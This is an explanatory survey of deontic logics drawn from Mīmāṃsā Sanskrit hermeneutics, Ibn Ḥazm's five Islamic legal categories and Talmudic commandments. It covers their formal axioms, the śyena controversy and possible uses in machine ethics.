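Ranking logics handle violations well, and systems of explicit norms handle exceptions well. In 2014, Horty listed combining these strengths as an open problem. Parent has made some progress on it by proving that the obligation part of the two-ranking logic translates faithfully into constrained input/output logic.

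## How was a deontic logic drawn from Sanskrit texts?

When Hilpinen and McNamara wrote their history of deontic logic, they found no secondary literature on South Asian texts, though the texts themselves were plentiful. Mīmāṃsā, a school of Sanskrit philosophy that flourished from the last centuries BCE into the twentieth century, focused on interpreting the commands in the Vedas, the sacred texts of Hinduism. Since the mid-2010s, a group around the logician Agata Ciabattoni in Vienna and the Sanskrit scholar Elisa Freschi has been translating the school's reasoning into formal logic.

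Mīmāṃsā authors held that the Vedas have no author, human or divine, so a reader cannot interpret a puzzling command by asking what its author intended. They also held that the Vedas never contradict themselves, so if two commands seem to conflict, the reader has misread at least one of them. To find the right reading, they relied on general principles of interpretation called *nyāyas*, which Indian jurists still use. The most important authors here are Kumārila and Prabhākara, both of the seventh century, and Maṇḍana, of the eighth.

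### Duties, recipes and prohibitions

The school distinguished several kinds of command. Fixed duties, such as a daily sacrifice, apply throughout a person's life, and occasional duties apply when something happens, such as the birth of a son. Elective duties apply only to people who want a particular result. Someone who wants rain, for example, should perform the Kārīrī sacrifice. Prohibitions can apply for a whole life, like the ban on killing, or only during a ritual. These commands also differ in their consequences, as van Berkel, Ciabattoni and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deontic Paradoxes in Mīmāṃsā Logics*.

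| Command | If you comply | If you do not |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or occasional duty | you gain a reward, usually happiness | you go without the reward |
| Elective duty | you gain the result you wanted | you go without that result |
| Prohibition | you gain nothing | you incur a sanction, usually bad karma |

The first two rows look alike, but authors agreed that nobody may skip a fixed duty. Their reasons differed; Kumārila's was that every human being wants happiness, while wanting rain is optional.

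Standard deontic logic (SDL) defines "forbidden" as "obligatory not to", but Mīmāṃsā authors rejected that definition. If lying is forbidden, an honest person only avoids a sanction, whereas if not lying is obligatory, an honest person earns a reward, because fulfilling this duty includes a mental act, the resolve not to lie. Since the outcomes differ, neither concept can be defined in terms of the other. Talmudic law also keeps the two apart. Elective duties have a third kind of outcome, and Kumārila considered them a third kind of command. Prabhākara instead considered them ordinary obligations conditional on a desire.

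The wording of a sentence does not settle which kind of command it is. *Mīmāṃsā on 'better-not' Permissions* (Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi, 2025) gives the example of a rule that one should eat "the five five-nailed animals". By one *nyāya*, a command must convey something new. People are already inclined to eat meat, so Mīmāṃsā authors read the rule as a ban on eating any other animal rather than an order to eat meat.

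Every command also has a condition, because it applies to particular people. For instance, only men of the three highest classes who have undergone initiation have a duty to recite the Vedas. Conditional obligation, written O(A/B), is therefore the natural starting point for a formalisation.

### From a phrase to an axiom

Mīmāṃsā authors never list their principles in one place. They apply them during staged debates, often in a compressed or picturesque phrase, and most of the texts are still untranslated. The researchers find and translate a passage, restate its reasoning in general terms, and write the result as an axiom.

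One such passage comes from the *Tantrarahasya*, a late treatise by Rāmānujācārya. He wrote, roughly, that when no other prescriptions establish the requirements of a duty, the one prescription available creates the four others that belong to it. The researchers' axiom is more general. It states that if doing one thing presupposes doing another, a duty to do the first is also a duty to do the second. Going from four ritual requirements to any two actions is a large generalization, and a specialist could dispute it, but the researchers have other support for the axiom because they trace it to three separate principles.

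In *Mīmāṃsā deontic logic* (2015), Ciabattoni, Freschi and colleagues studied about forty *nyāyas* and arrived at basic Mīmāṃsā deontic logic (bMDL). It has three axioms for obligation, in which □ means "necessarily" and ↔ means "if and only if".

| Principle | Axiom |
|---|---|
| P1. If doing A requires doing B, a duty to do A is also a duty to do B. | (□(A → B) ∧ O(A/C)) → O(B/C) |
| P2. Two actions that exclude each other cannot both be duties for the same people under the same conditions. | □(A → ¬B) → ¬(O(A/C) ∧ O(B/C)) |
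| P3. If two conditions always pick out the same people, a duty under one is a duty under the other. | (□(B ↔ C) ∧ O(A/B)) → O(A/C) |

P1 is the inheritance rule of SDL in conditional form. It suits rituals, because completing a ritual requires performing the smaller rites that make it up, but it also brings back Ross's paradox.

P2 comes from the principle that nobody should have to use one thing for two incompatible purposes at once, which the school called the principle of the half-hen. P2 resembles SDL's axiom D, but it applies only when the two duties have the same condition.

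P3 transfers an obligation from one condition to another only if the two are equivalent. If a ritual is obligatory for all bachelors, P3 implies that it is obligatory for all unmarried men, since these are the same people. P3 does not imply that the ritual is obligatory for all unmarried blond men.

The group later gave prohibition its own operator, with matching axioms. For prohibition, P1 is reversed, so whatever requires a forbidden act is itself forbidden. For example, if people may not cross the ocean, they may not take a job on the other side. P2 also rules out an act being both obligatory and forbidden under the same condition.

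The researchers inferred a fourth principle from a remark that a new cloth for the *mahāvrata* ritual is "additional, because it has a different purpose". Under this principle, two fixed duties combine into a joint duty if a person can fulfil both. For example, someone who ought to brush their teeth and ought to floss ought to do both, since each serves its own purpose. Elective sacrifices do not combine this way, because when two serve the same purpose, one is enough.

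These logics come only partly from the texts. The researchers can support their use of classical logic with a passage in which the philosopher Jayanta infers one alternative from the denial of the other. But they found no Mīmāṃsā theory of necessity, so they borrowed one modern system and then another. They have also had to revise their axioms. In the 2025 logic, a command can concern only what people are able both to do and to leave undone. The original P1 conflicts with this because everything implies a tautology, so any duty would entail a duty to make a tautology true. The new version of P1 therefore excludes whatever is necessary. Such changes are normal in interpretation, but they mean that the axioms are hypotheses about the texts and may need correcting as more passages are translated.

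### Obligations as entries in a list

bMDL uses neighbourhood semantics, in which each world has its own list of obligations. Because these obligations are conditional, the entries are pairs (X, Y), where X and Y are sets of worlds. O(A/B) is true at a world if its list contains the pair whose first member is the set of A-worlds and whose second member is the set of B-worlds.

The first two axioms become rules about which pairs the list contains. By P1, if (X, Y) is on the list, so is every pair that replaces X with a larger set including X. By P2, if (X, Y) is on the list, the pair that replaces X with all the worlds outside X is not. P3 needs no separate rule because two conditions that always hold together pick out the same set of worlds.

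No rule connects entries that have different second members. For example, an entry for the set of worlds where someone is unmarried does not determine what the list contains for the smaller set where he is unmarried and blond.

Ciabattoni and colleagues gave a proof-search procedure for bMDL that always ends, so a program can decide whether any proposed conclusion follows. If it finds no proof, they can use the failed search to build a model in which the conclusion is false.

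### The śyena controversy

The śyena is a one-day rite that supposedly kills the sacrificer's enemy. The Vedas prescribe it to anyone who wants to kill an enemy, but they also forbid harming any living being. Sanskrit philosophers argued about these two commands for more than two thousand years. Prabhākara, Kumārila and Maṇḍana all concluded that nobody should perform the rite, but for different reasons.

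Let *e* stand for "someone desires to kill an enemy", *s* for "they perform the śyena", *d* for "they cause a death" and *h* for "they harm a living being". Van Berkel and colleagues write the controversy as four sentences, the first two translated from Sanskrit and the others taken from the school's arguments.

| Sentence | Prabhākara | Kumārila | Maṇḍana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever desires to kill an enemy should perform the śyena | O(*s*/*e*) | E(*s*/*e*) | I(*s*/death/*e*) |
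| Nobody should harm any living being | F(*h*/⊤) | F(*h*/⊤) | I(*h*/bad karma/⊤) |
| Performing the śyena causes a death | □(*s* → *d*) | □(*s* → *d*) | □(*s* → *d*) |
| Causing a death is harming | □(*d* → *h*) | □(*d* → *h*) | □(*d* → *h*) |

E marks an elective duty, and I(*s*/death/*e*) means that the śyena is an instrument for bringing about a death when someone has the desire. ⊤ is a tautology, so F(*h*/⊤) is an unconditional prohibition.

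### Why Prabhākara's version is consistent

For Prabhākara, the first sentence is a real obligation. It is easy to see how a contradiction might arise.

1. O(*s*/*e*) (premise)
2. F(*h*/⊤) (premise)
3. □(*s* → *h*) (from the last two sentences in the table)
4. F(*h*/*e*) (from 2, if a general prohibition carries over to a special condition)
5. F(*s*/*e*) (from 3 and 4, by P1 for prohibitions)
6. ¬O(*s*/*e*) (from 5, by P2)

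Line 6 contradicts line 1, but the logic has no rule that yields line 4. The prohibition on harm is an entry for the set of all worlds, and it implies nothing about the smaller set where someone desires to kill. One can still derive F(*s*/⊤), meaning that the śyena is forbidden in general, but its condition differs from that of O(*s*/*e*), so P2 does not apply.

The researchers confirm the consistency with a model of eight worlds, one for each possible combination of the four facts. This table shows which commands someone breaks in each world.

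| What happens | Without the desire to kill | With the desire to kill |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes to harm | none | the duty to perform the śyena |
| Someone comes to harm but survives | the prohibition | both |
| Someone dies by other means | the prohibition | both |
| Someone dies through the śyena | the prohibition | the prohibition |

A person can avoid breaking any command only by harming nobody and having no desire to kill. This makes sense of a remark by Prabhākara that the Indologist Stcherbatsky dismissed as meaningless in 1926. Prabhākara held that the Vedas make the śyena rite obligatory without impelling anyone to perform it, because a prescription tells people what has to be done but "does not say that it has to be done". In the model, the conditional duty holds in every world, but people can avoid breaking it by never acquiring the desire. The logic also lacks factual detachment,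 so the desire and the conditional duty do not yield a plain obligation to perform the rite.

The proof of consistency is weaker support for Prabhākara than it seems. A Vedic command to harm someone every Tuesday would also be consistent with F(*h*/⊤), because commands in this logic can contradict each other only if their conditions are exactly equivalent, as Van Berkel and colleagues acknowledge. They test the logic on a puzzle by Prakken and Sergot about an assassin. One code forbids killing the witness but requires offering him a cigarette if you do, and an unrelated code forbids ever offering cigarettes. Prakken and Sergot thought the two rules about cigarettes ought to conflict, but in Prabhākara's logic they don't.

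His answer is more than a technicality because he regarded the desire to kill as an irreversible decision to kill, which already violates the prohibition on harm. The śyena is then a contrary-to-duty obligation, much like the duty to murder gently. By Parent's test, a specific rule is instead an exception if one can obey the general rule while the specific rule's condition holds. If a desire were only a wish, the śyena would pass this test, since people can wish an enemy dead without harming anybody. The Vedas would then contain an exception to the ban on harm for anyone who wished an enemy dead. The choice between these readings depends on a claim about human psychology that the formula leaves out, since *e* is just a letter in it.

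### Kumārila's recipe and Maṇḍana's instrument

Kumārila's simpler answer is that an elective duty is a recipe that reliably produces a result, and nobody has to follow a recipe. His logic adds the operator E to Prabhākara's. Counterparts of P1 and P3 hold for E, and nothing impossible can be elective, but P2 does not apply to E and no axiom links it to obligation or prohibition. Therefore, a person who desires to kill and does nothing breaks no command.

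Kumārila's solution is also more robust, because it would remain consistent even if general prohibitions did carry over to special conditions, so that F(*s*/*e*) followed. F(*s*/*e*) would contradict Prabhākara's O(*s*/*e*), but it is compatible with Kumārila's E(*s*/*e*). Similarly, a book can explain how to make a poison that the law forbids anyone to make without contradicting the law.

Maṇḍana went further and treated every command as a statement about means and ends. "If you desire rain, perform the Kārīrī" becomes "the Kārīrī is an instrument for getting rain". In the formal version, an action is an instrument for a result in certain circumstances if four conditions hold.

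- Whenever those circumstances hold, performing the action guarantees the result.
- The circumstances are possible.
- The agent can perform the action in them.
- The agent can also refrain from it.

An action is obligatory if it is an instrument for reducing bad karma and not for accumulating it, and forbidden if the reverse is true. An elective duty is an instrument for some other result, such as rain or a death.

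The definition resembles the Anderson–Kanger reduction, but Kanger called an act obligatory if the good state of affairs requires it, whereas Maṇḍana required only that the act bring about the good result. His logic therefore avoids Ross's paradox. If mailing the letter reduces bad karma, it does not follow that mailing or burning it does, since someone could do the latter by burning it. But P1 also fails, because a preparatory act that a sacrifice requires need not reduce bad karma by itself, and so need not be obligatory. Maṇḍana had to add that no rational person would leave out such an act.

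For the śyena, the argument runs as follows.

1. The śyena is an instrument for a death when someone desires to kill. (premise)
2. Harming is an instrument for bad karma in all circumstances. (premise)
3. Whoever performs the śyena harms someone. (from the last two sentences in the table)
4. The śyena is an instrument for bad karma when someone desires to kill. (from 1, 2 and 3)

Unless the rite also reduces bad karma, it is both elective and forbidden for the same people. Here the ban on harm does extend to the special condition, because the ban rests on a claim about consequences. If harming always brings bad karma, it also does so when the harmer wants to kill.

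Of the three authors, only Maṇḍana accepts that there is a real conflict, as van Berkel, Ciabattoni and colleagues point out in *The Gentle Murder Paradox in Sanskrit Philosophy*. He resolves it by arguing that everyone's desire to avoid bad karma outweighs any worldly desire, so no rational person would accept the bad karma that the rite brings. This last step is outside the logic, which cannot compare the strength of desires.

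Van Berkel and colleagues report that Maṇḍana's logic solves every standard paradox they tried, including some that the other two logics cannot solve. The result depends heavily on translation. Each English "ought" can be translated as either an obligation to act or a prohibition on not acting. Chisholm's story can be written in this logic in eight ways, four of which are consistent. The researchers choose among them by asking whether a reward or a sanction seems to be at stake. This method is reasonable but leaves much to judgement.

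The rival Sāṅkhya school let prohibitions override prescriptions whenever the two conflict. Veṅkaṭanātha, traditionally dated to 1269–1370, thought that someone determined to kill should use the śyena, since it causes the enemy less suffering and the killer less bad karma. He thought it could even be obligatory as a way to stop someone about to do great damage. In the twentieth century, U. T. Vīrarāghavācārya limited the śyena to defence against an attacker.

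All of these authors worked from the same commands, so they agreed on the content of the norms. Sāṅkhya's answer rests on priority. Kumārila and Prabhākara differ over structure, because one recognises a kind of command that the other does not. A programmer who wanted to give a machine "the" deontic logic of Mīmāṃsā would have to choose between them.

### Permission and specificity

Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi have since added permission to the logic. In SDL, whatever is obligatory is permitted, and so is whatever no norm forbids. Mīmāṃsā authors accepted neither principle. They held that norms do not apply to most everyday acts, and they recognised a permission only where it makes an exception to an existing prohibition or to a duty to refrain. For example, Brahmins are normally forbidden to sell anything, but they may sell goods in times of distress. Permission to do what is already a duty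 would add no new information, so the Vedas contain no such permissions.

The permitted act is also one that people had better not perform. The logic has an axiom for each of these features.

- P(A/B) → (F(A/⊤) ∨ O(¬A/⊤)): if something is permitted under a condition, it is forbidden in general, or there is a general duty to refrain from it.
- ¬(P(A/B) ∧ O(A/B)): nothing is both permitted and obligatory under the same condition.
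- P(A/B) → Pref_B(¬A): if A is permitted given B, then refraining from A is preferable to A given B.

Pref compares only worlds that are identical except for the permitted act. Without that restriction, a world where someone declines a permitted glass of wine and then commits a serious crime might count as better than one where they drink the wine and do nothing wrong.

Kumārila himself distinguishes two grades of permission. Someone who eats meat to avoid starvation relies on a general allowance for hardship and incurs a small sanction, which a ritual of expiation cancels. Where the Vedas grant a specific permission, there is no sanction, and anyone who still abstains earns a reward. Freschi describes this in *Mīmāṃsā and Dharmaśāstra Sources on Permissions* as room for a supererogatory resolution, one that goes beyond what is required. The 2025 logic can express the second case by combining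 a general duty to refrain with a specific permission, but it does not separate the two grades. The permitted act is close to what Meinong called excusable.

This concept of permission is useful but narrow. If you have promised to speak at a conference and your daughter needs surgery that day, you may withdraw, but you still owe the organisers an apology. The apology is hard to explain if permission is only the absence of a prohibition, but it is to be expected if permission allows you to do something regrettable. However, the logic has no unconditional permissions. In it, a right to vote would imply that it is better not to vote, and Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi are clear that the logic cannot describe rights.

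Other work by the group addresses the logic's worst weakness, which is that commands do not carry over to narrower conditions. This gap also keeps Prabhākara's position consistent. The work draws on a principle of specificity discussed by Kumārila, by which the more specific of two conflicting commands prevails. In the formal version, a command carries over to narrower conditions unless a more specific command conflicts with it. The ban on harm would then hold on Tuesdays without a separate command for that day. However, this method treats the more specific command as an exception, whereas for Prabhākara someone who decides to kill has still violated the general prohibition.

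### From ritual to machines

The proposed use in machine ethics starts from Veṅkaṭanātha's idea that there can be a best way to do what one should not do at all. Ciabattoni and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that will harm somebody whatever it does. No option is acceptable, but the system should still give instructions that avoid the worst outcome. They suggest in a closing remark that extensions of bMDL could help it reason about such choices, but they do not develop this into a design. WWTF, the Vienna science fund that supported the research, lists computer ethics among the fields that might benefit, but classifies the project as 55% mathematical logic, 40% Indology and 5% artificial intelligence.

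Let *u* stand for "harm is unavoidable" and *l* for "the car does the least harm it can". An engineer can write F(*h*/⊤) and O(*l*/*u*), together with the fact that someone comes to harm whenever *u* holds. These are consistent in Prabhākara's logic, as the śyena sentences are. The car can therefore represent both a ban on harm and a duty to do the least harm when harm is unavoidable, without contradiction, which SDL cannot do in any straightforward way.

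The engineer's model of the emergency must include some worlds in which nobody comes to harm, even when the car can no longer reach them. If harm occurred in every world, the ban on harm would be contradictory, because P1 and P2 together imply that nothing unavoidable is forbidden. Maṇḍana's logic has a more serious problem, because by his definition an act is forbidden in all circumstances only if the agent can refrain from it in all circumstances. A general ban on harm therefore implies that the car's predicament cannot occur.

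Without factual detachment, the car cannot derive an unconditional instruction from O(*l*/*u*) and the fact that *u* holds. A programmer could add a step that looks up every command whose condition is met, but in the emergency this returns both the ban on harm and the duty to do the least harm. Preferring the more specific command would select the second. The Vedas supplied the corresponding rule for the śyena, but for the car someone had to write O(*l*/*u*) and decide what counts as the least harm, which is the part people disagree about.

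The assumptions about the source of the rules are harder to transfer. Mīmāṃsā authors worked with a fixed set of commands that nobody could add to. They could assume that the commands were consistent and treat any apparent conflict as a misreading. Traffic law, a company's policies and a passenger's instructions come from different people, who may want incompatible things. If two of them give a car opposite orders under the same condition, P2 turns this into a contradiction, from which any statement follows because the logic is classical. The principle that every command adds something new also fails, because legislators repeat themselves and their rules overlap.

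Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi restrict their account of permission to the Vedas because they think the principles of interpretation apply only to a closed body of rules. In a conversation, each new remark can change what the speakers take for granted, so an earlier permission may need reinterpreting, including one that a user has given an assistant.

A written code that stays fixed while a machine applies it, such as a hospital protocol or the rules of a competition, is a much closer match. A designer working with such a code could adopt the novelty principle and specificity as working assumptions, and treat a contradiction as a sign that the drafters should review the text. Kumārila's distinction between duties and recipes applies even without a closed code. For example, a machine that reads "to erase the disk, run this command" in a manual has learned how to erase the disk but has not been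 told to erase it.

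## What do Islamic and Jewish law add to obligation, permission and prohibition?

Mīmāṃsā authors distinguished commands by the consequences of obeying or ignoring them. Muslim jurists also classified acts by their consequences, but they used five categories, two of which have no counterpart in standard deontic logic (SDL). Interpreters of Jewish law recognized two kinds of commandment and, like the Mīmāṃsā school, denied that one is the other with a "not" added.

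### The five categories of Islamic law

In the 1020s Ibn Ḥazm of Córdoba wrote an introduction to Aristotelian logic that took its examples from Islamic law. *Ibn Ḥazm on Heteronomous Imperatives* (Rahman, Zidani and Young, 2022) translates the relevant chapter and sets out his definitions. He classified an act by whether doing it brings a reward, a sanction or neither, and by which of these three results from not doing it. This gives nine combinations.

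| | Omitting it: reward | Omitting it: neither | Omitting it: sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing it: reward | – | recommended | obligatory |
| Doing it: neither | reprehended | evenly permitted | – |
| Doing it: sanction | forbidden | – | – |

In Islamic law, fasting in Ramadan is obligatory and eating pork is forbidden. Ibn Ḥazm's examples of the other categories are two voluntary cycles of prayer (recommended), eating while reclining (reprehended) and dyeing a garment any colour (evenly permitted).

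He did not use the four empty cells, but it is easy to say what each would mean.

- **Reward either way.** If one of your parents is ill at home and the other is ill abroad, you might earn credit for staying and credit for going. The category would give you no help in choosing.
- **Nothing for doing, a sanction for omitting.** This is a duty that earns no credit, such as paying a parking charge.
- **A sanction for doing, nothing for omitting.** This is a bare ban. Criminal law consists largely of these, since nobody gets a reward for not committing burglary. Mīmāṃsā prohibitions also belong here.
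- **A sanction either way.** This is a dilemma with no innocent way out.

The last three are missing because Ibn Ḥazm always paired a sanction for one choice with a reward for the other. Anyone who resists a temptation to sin is therefore rewarded, and nobody can face a dilemma.

"Permitted" also has a narrower meaning here than in SDL. Ibn Ḥazm divided permitted acts into the recommended, the reprehended and the evenly permitted, which leaves out obligatory acts, though SDL counts them as permitted. But he seems to have used a broader sense in another work. According to Rahman and colleagues, he called an act forbidden there if it is not permissible to do it, and obligatory if it is not permissible to omit it, which matches the traditional equivalences.

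Unlike most jurists, Ibn Ḥazm treated the recommended and the reprehended as kinds of permitted act. This gave him three kinds of permitted act to match three kinds of possible event. He paired the obligatory with the necessary, such as the sun's rising each morning, and the forbidden with the impossible, such as staying under water for a whole day. Between them he put the nearly possible (rain from thick winter clouds), the distantly possible (a few cowards defeating many brave soldiers) and the purely possible (a man who is standing may walk or sit).

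The parallel is looser in the middle, between possible events and permitted acts, because the kinds of possible event differ in likelihood and the kinds of permitted act differ in what they earn. In *Ibn Ḥazm on Heteronomous Imperatives and Modality* (2018), an earlier version of their study, Rahman, Zidani and Young suggest that the two are linked because people are more likely to do what brings a reward. They add that no text shows Ibn Ḥazm making this connection.

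### Praise and blame

ʿAbd al-Jabbār (d. 1025), a judge and theologian of the rationalist Muʿtazilite school, defined similar categories by what people deserve. The 2018 version lists his definitions.

- An act is evil if whoever does it deserves blame.
- It is recommended if whoever does it deserves praise and whoever omits it does not deserve blame.
- It is merely permissible if neither person deserves praise or blame.
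- It is obligatory if whoever omits it deserves blame.

The first and last definitions each mention either doing the act or refraining from it, but not both. An obligatory act need not earn praise, so paying a parking charge can be obligatory, although it fits no category in Ibn Ḥazm's table. But eating while reclining now fits none of the four definitions if refraining deserves praise and reclining deserves no blame.

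Hilpinen and McNamara remarked in their history that ʿAbd al-Jabbār's scheme is close to Alexius Meinong's, except that it has no category for the excusable. Ibn Ḥazm's reprehended acts supply that category. His table also satisfies Meinong's law of omission, by which an act is meritorious exactly when omitting it is excusable, because exchanging "doing" and "omitting" in the row for recommended acts gives the row for reprehended acts.

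ʿAbd al-Jabbār had a broader category, the "not obligatory", for everything that people may omit without blame. It includes the evil, the merely permissible and the recommended, much like "omissible" in the modern scheme. Rahman and colleagues count this as a logical advantage, since one can infer that a recommended act is not obligatory.

His critics objected that the definitions were circular, because saying that someone "deserves" blame is already a normative claim. He replied that an obligatory act is one whose omission "corresponds" to evil. Ibn Ḥazm avoided the problem by taking reward and sanction as basic. This works if they are simply what God will do, but it is harder to carry over to a secular system. For modern law, Rahman and colleagues suggest reading reward and sanction as "law-abiding" and "law-breaking", but this makes the middle categories hard to tell apart. Dyeing a garment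 and not dyeing it are surely both law-abiding, so the evenly permitted would fall in the cell for "reward either way". An extra prayer and its omission would go there too.

### Beyond the call of duty

J. O. Urmson revived the subject of supererogatory acts, which are good but not required, in a 1958 essay on saints and heroes. He argued that dividing acts into duties, permissible acts and wrongs leaves no room for such acts. SDL has the same limitation. Adding "optional" and "not optional" turns its square of statuses into a hexagon, and *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) uses these six statuses as the standard scheme. In this scheme, an extra prayer, a meal eaten while reclining and a newly dyed garment are all simply optional.

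In the 1990s Paul McNamara developed a logic that subdivides optional acts by ranking the acceptable worlds. In the borrowed car example, you return the car on time in both acceptable worlds. The world in which you also buy your friend dinner ranks higher, and in the other you do only the minimum. In McNamara's logic, an act goes beyond the call of duty if it is permissible and doing the minimum excludes it, as with buying dinner. An act is permissibly suboptimal if it is permissible and doing the best excludes it, as with not buying dinner.

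These two notions resemble "recommended" and "reprehended", but when there are more than two options, one act can fall under both notions. Suppose you could return the car and do nothing more, return it and buy dinner, or return it and spend the dinner money on repairing its brakes, which is best. Buying dinner is beyond the call of duty, because doing the minimum rules it out, and also permissibly suboptimal, because doing the best rules it out. Ibn Ḥazm's definitions cannot classify one act as both recommended and reprehended, because they compare doing an act only with omitting it. In this example, omitting the dinner could mean doing something better or something worse.

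Joerden, in *Deontological Square, Hexagon, and Decagon* (2012), keeps the geometrical approach but extends the traditional scheme to ten positions to include supererogatory behaviour. He uses the resulting figure to interpret terms in Islamic law. The obligatory, the forbidden and the optional make six statuses when counted with their negations, and Ibn Ḥazm's five categories would make ten in the same way.

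### Judging what people do

Rahman and colleagues think SDL misrepresents Ibn Ḥazm's view because it applies its operators to sentences, while he attached rewards and sanctions to the acts people perform. They therefore rebuild his definitions in Per Martin-Löf's constructive type theory, where a proposition is a type whose members are the things that make it true, and *a* : A means that *a* is a member of A. If A is the act-type "paying the alms tax", each payment is a member of A. The members of ¬A are omissions, in which someone refrains from paying it.

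One reason for using types is that some predicates make sense only for a particular kind of thing. For example, someone can be good as a cobbler but bad as a neighbour. Similarly, the sanction for killing differs from the sanction for not paying the alms tax, so each type of act gets its own predicates R ("brings a reward") and S ("brings a sanction").

In slightly simplified notation, A is obligatory if

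(∀*y* : A)(do(*y*) = *x* → R(*y*)) ∧ (∀*z* : ¬A)(omit(*z*) = *x* → S(*z*)), given *x* : A ∨ ¬A

Here *x* is the person's choice between doing A and omitting it, and ∀ means "for every". The first half means that if the person chose a performance *y*, then *y* brings a reward. The second half means that if the person chose an omission *z*, then *z* brings a sanction. The definition of a forbidden act swaps R and S. The definitions of the other three categories use ¬R ∧ ¬S wherever the table has "neither".

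The words after "given" state a presupposition. Islamic law applies the five categories only to people who are legally accountable and free to choose. Many modern systems treat "ought implies can" as an axiom about obligation, but Islamic law makes a real choice a precondition of all five categories. An excuse can be added to the second half of the formula as a further condition. For instance, someone travelling does not incur the sanction for not fasting in Ramadan.

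The formula resembles the Anderson–Kanger reduction with a reward added. In the type-theoretic version, the reward blocks Ross's paradox. A duty to mail the letter or burn it would require every performance of "mail or burn" to bring a reward, including a burning. The duty to mail the letter guarantees a reward only for mailing, so a duty to mail or burn it does not follow. Maṇḍana's logic avoids the paradox for much the same reason, and both have a similar drawback. If mailing the letter requires buying a stamp, the duty to mail it does not imply a duty to buy the stamp, because someone could buy the stamp and never mail the letter.

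A more awkward consequence is that every performance of an obligatory act brings a reward, however badly the person does it. It therefore matters what counts as a performance, and jurists have two further categories for this, valid and invalid. A prayer without the bow and the prostration is invalid, so one could say that it isn't a member of the type "prayer".

Rahman and colleagues say they have a logical analysis of norms but not yet a logic of norms. In *La Dialogique de la présence de Suhrawardī et les modalités déontiques*, Rahman, Seck and colleagues (2024) take first steps towards such a logic by adding branching time and a dialogue in which one speaker must justify claims to another. They argue that possible worlds explain too little, since a driver who runs a red light is later penalised in the real world, not in a possible one. They also think their approach will work outside Islamic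 thought.

Joep Lameer, a historian of Arabic logic, has analysed the same texts with modal operators, which build new propositions out of old ones. Rahman and colleagues call his work complementary to theirs, but insist that one cannot understand Ibn Ḥazm's parallel between law and nature without choices, rewards and performances. The operator reading is practical because it fits logicians' existing tools and makes it easy to put one norm inside another. The two readings may also be closer than they look, since Rahman and colleagues add "for every choice *x*" to the front of their formula, which turns it into an ordinary proposition that can stand inside a larger one.

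A deeper disagreement is about what the formalisation is for. Most Sunni schools extended the law by analogy. If a text forbids wine because it intoxicates, a jurist can forbid another drink that intoxicates. Rahman and colleagues think their analysis is mainly useful for such arguments, for or against applying an old ruling to a new case. Ibn Ḥazm, a literalist, rejected all reasoning by analogy and held that everything is permissible unless the law forbids it. He meant his parallel to explain Greek logic to jurists, not to help them interpret scripture. A program based on his view would need his five categories and a permissive default, but no rule for extending a ban to new cases, while a program based on his opponents' view would need to represent the reason behind each ruling. Jurists also disputed whether such reasons work like causes in nature.

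### Software agents with five categories

Ahmad, Mustapha and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence for A Normative Framework*, based software agents on the five categories. They treat the obligatory and the forbidden as strict rules, and the recommended, neutral and disliked as softer norms that an agent may break. They represent validity as a set of preconditions.

One example is a lecturer who has to submit an examination paper between weeks 10 and 14 of a term. Submitting it in the first five days of week 10 is recommended, submitting it in the last two days of week 14 is disliked, and submitting it between those periods is neutral. Submitting it late is forbidden, and a paper in any format other than PDF is invalid.

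The implementation used JADE, a Java platform for software agents, with the norms written in a rule language called JESS. Two simulations, each with 100 agents, ran over 14 days. In the first, "blind" agents pursued the goal without considering rewards or penalties, and mostly submitted on days 11 and 12. In the second, agents that took the norms into account mostly submitted on days 5 and 6.

This shows that the program runs and that the rewards influence its agents. It is weak evidence for the five categories, because agents rewarded for submitting early can be expected to do so. A better test would have compared them with agents that had an ordinary deadline and a bonus for being early. The simulation also tested only timing, and no agent had to choose between two norms.

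A more basic problem is that Ahmad and colleagues formally define obligation and prohibition by the same five conditions, so only the names distinguish them. They also added a rule that an agent who completes a task in the disliked period more than three times commits a violation. This rule is sensible for managing lecturers but, unlike Ibn Ḥazm's table, it makes the status of an act depend on the agent's record.

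### Two kinds of commandment

Jewish tradition counts 613 commandments in the Torah and divides them into positive commandments and prohibitions. Michael Abraham, a rabbi who has developed a logic of the Talmud with the logicians Dov Gabbay and Uri Schild, argues against the natural assumption that positive commandments require people to act and prohibitions require them to refrain. In the lecture *Deontic Logic and the Relationship Between Prohibitions and Obligations*, his evidence includes a rule for counting commandments from the medieval jurist Maimonides.

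The Torah contains both a command to rest on the Sabbath and a prohibition on working that day. Both require the same behaviour, and Maimonides normally counted repeated commandments only once, but he counted these as two, one positive and one negative. The positive commandment to rest therefore requires people to refrain from work. Some prohibitions also require people to act, such as "Do not stand idly by your neighbour's blood", which obliges a bystander to attempt a rescue.

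Scholars disagree about what separates positive commandments from prohibitions. According to Abraham, the historian Aharon Shemesh holds that the distinction was originally between acting and refraining, but later came to depend on wording, so that a commandment is positive if the Torah states it positively. Abraham accepts that wording is a sign of the difference, but not that it is the difference. On his account, a positive commandment describes a good state for people to be in, and a prohibition describes a bad state to stay out of. If the good state is 1, the bad state is −1 and a neutral state between them is 0, then a person who avoids −1 may only reach 0.

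The Torah, for example, commands people to build a parapet around their roof and forbids them to leave a deadly hazard in their house. Someone who buys a house that already has a parapet never fulfils the commandment to build one, but doesn't violate the prohibition either. Someone whom others prevent from carrying out a positive commandment has still not fulfilled it, but someone forced to do something forbidden has committed no violation. People must spend up to a fifth of their wealth to fulfil a positive commandment, and all of it if necessary to avoid breaking a prohibition.

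### Separate operators and separate ideal worlds

The Talmudic logic has one pair of operators for what the commandments contain and another for what a person should do in the end.

| Level | Operators | Are "obligatory" and "forbidden not to" equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Commandments | O_T and F_T | no |
| Practical rulings | O_D and F_D | yes |

Saving someone's life on the Sabbath may require forbidden work. At the level of commandments, the obligation to save the person and the prohibition on the work both remain in force. The practical ruling is to save the life. At the level of rulings, SDL's equivalence causes no problem, because if you must save someone, you are forbidden not to.

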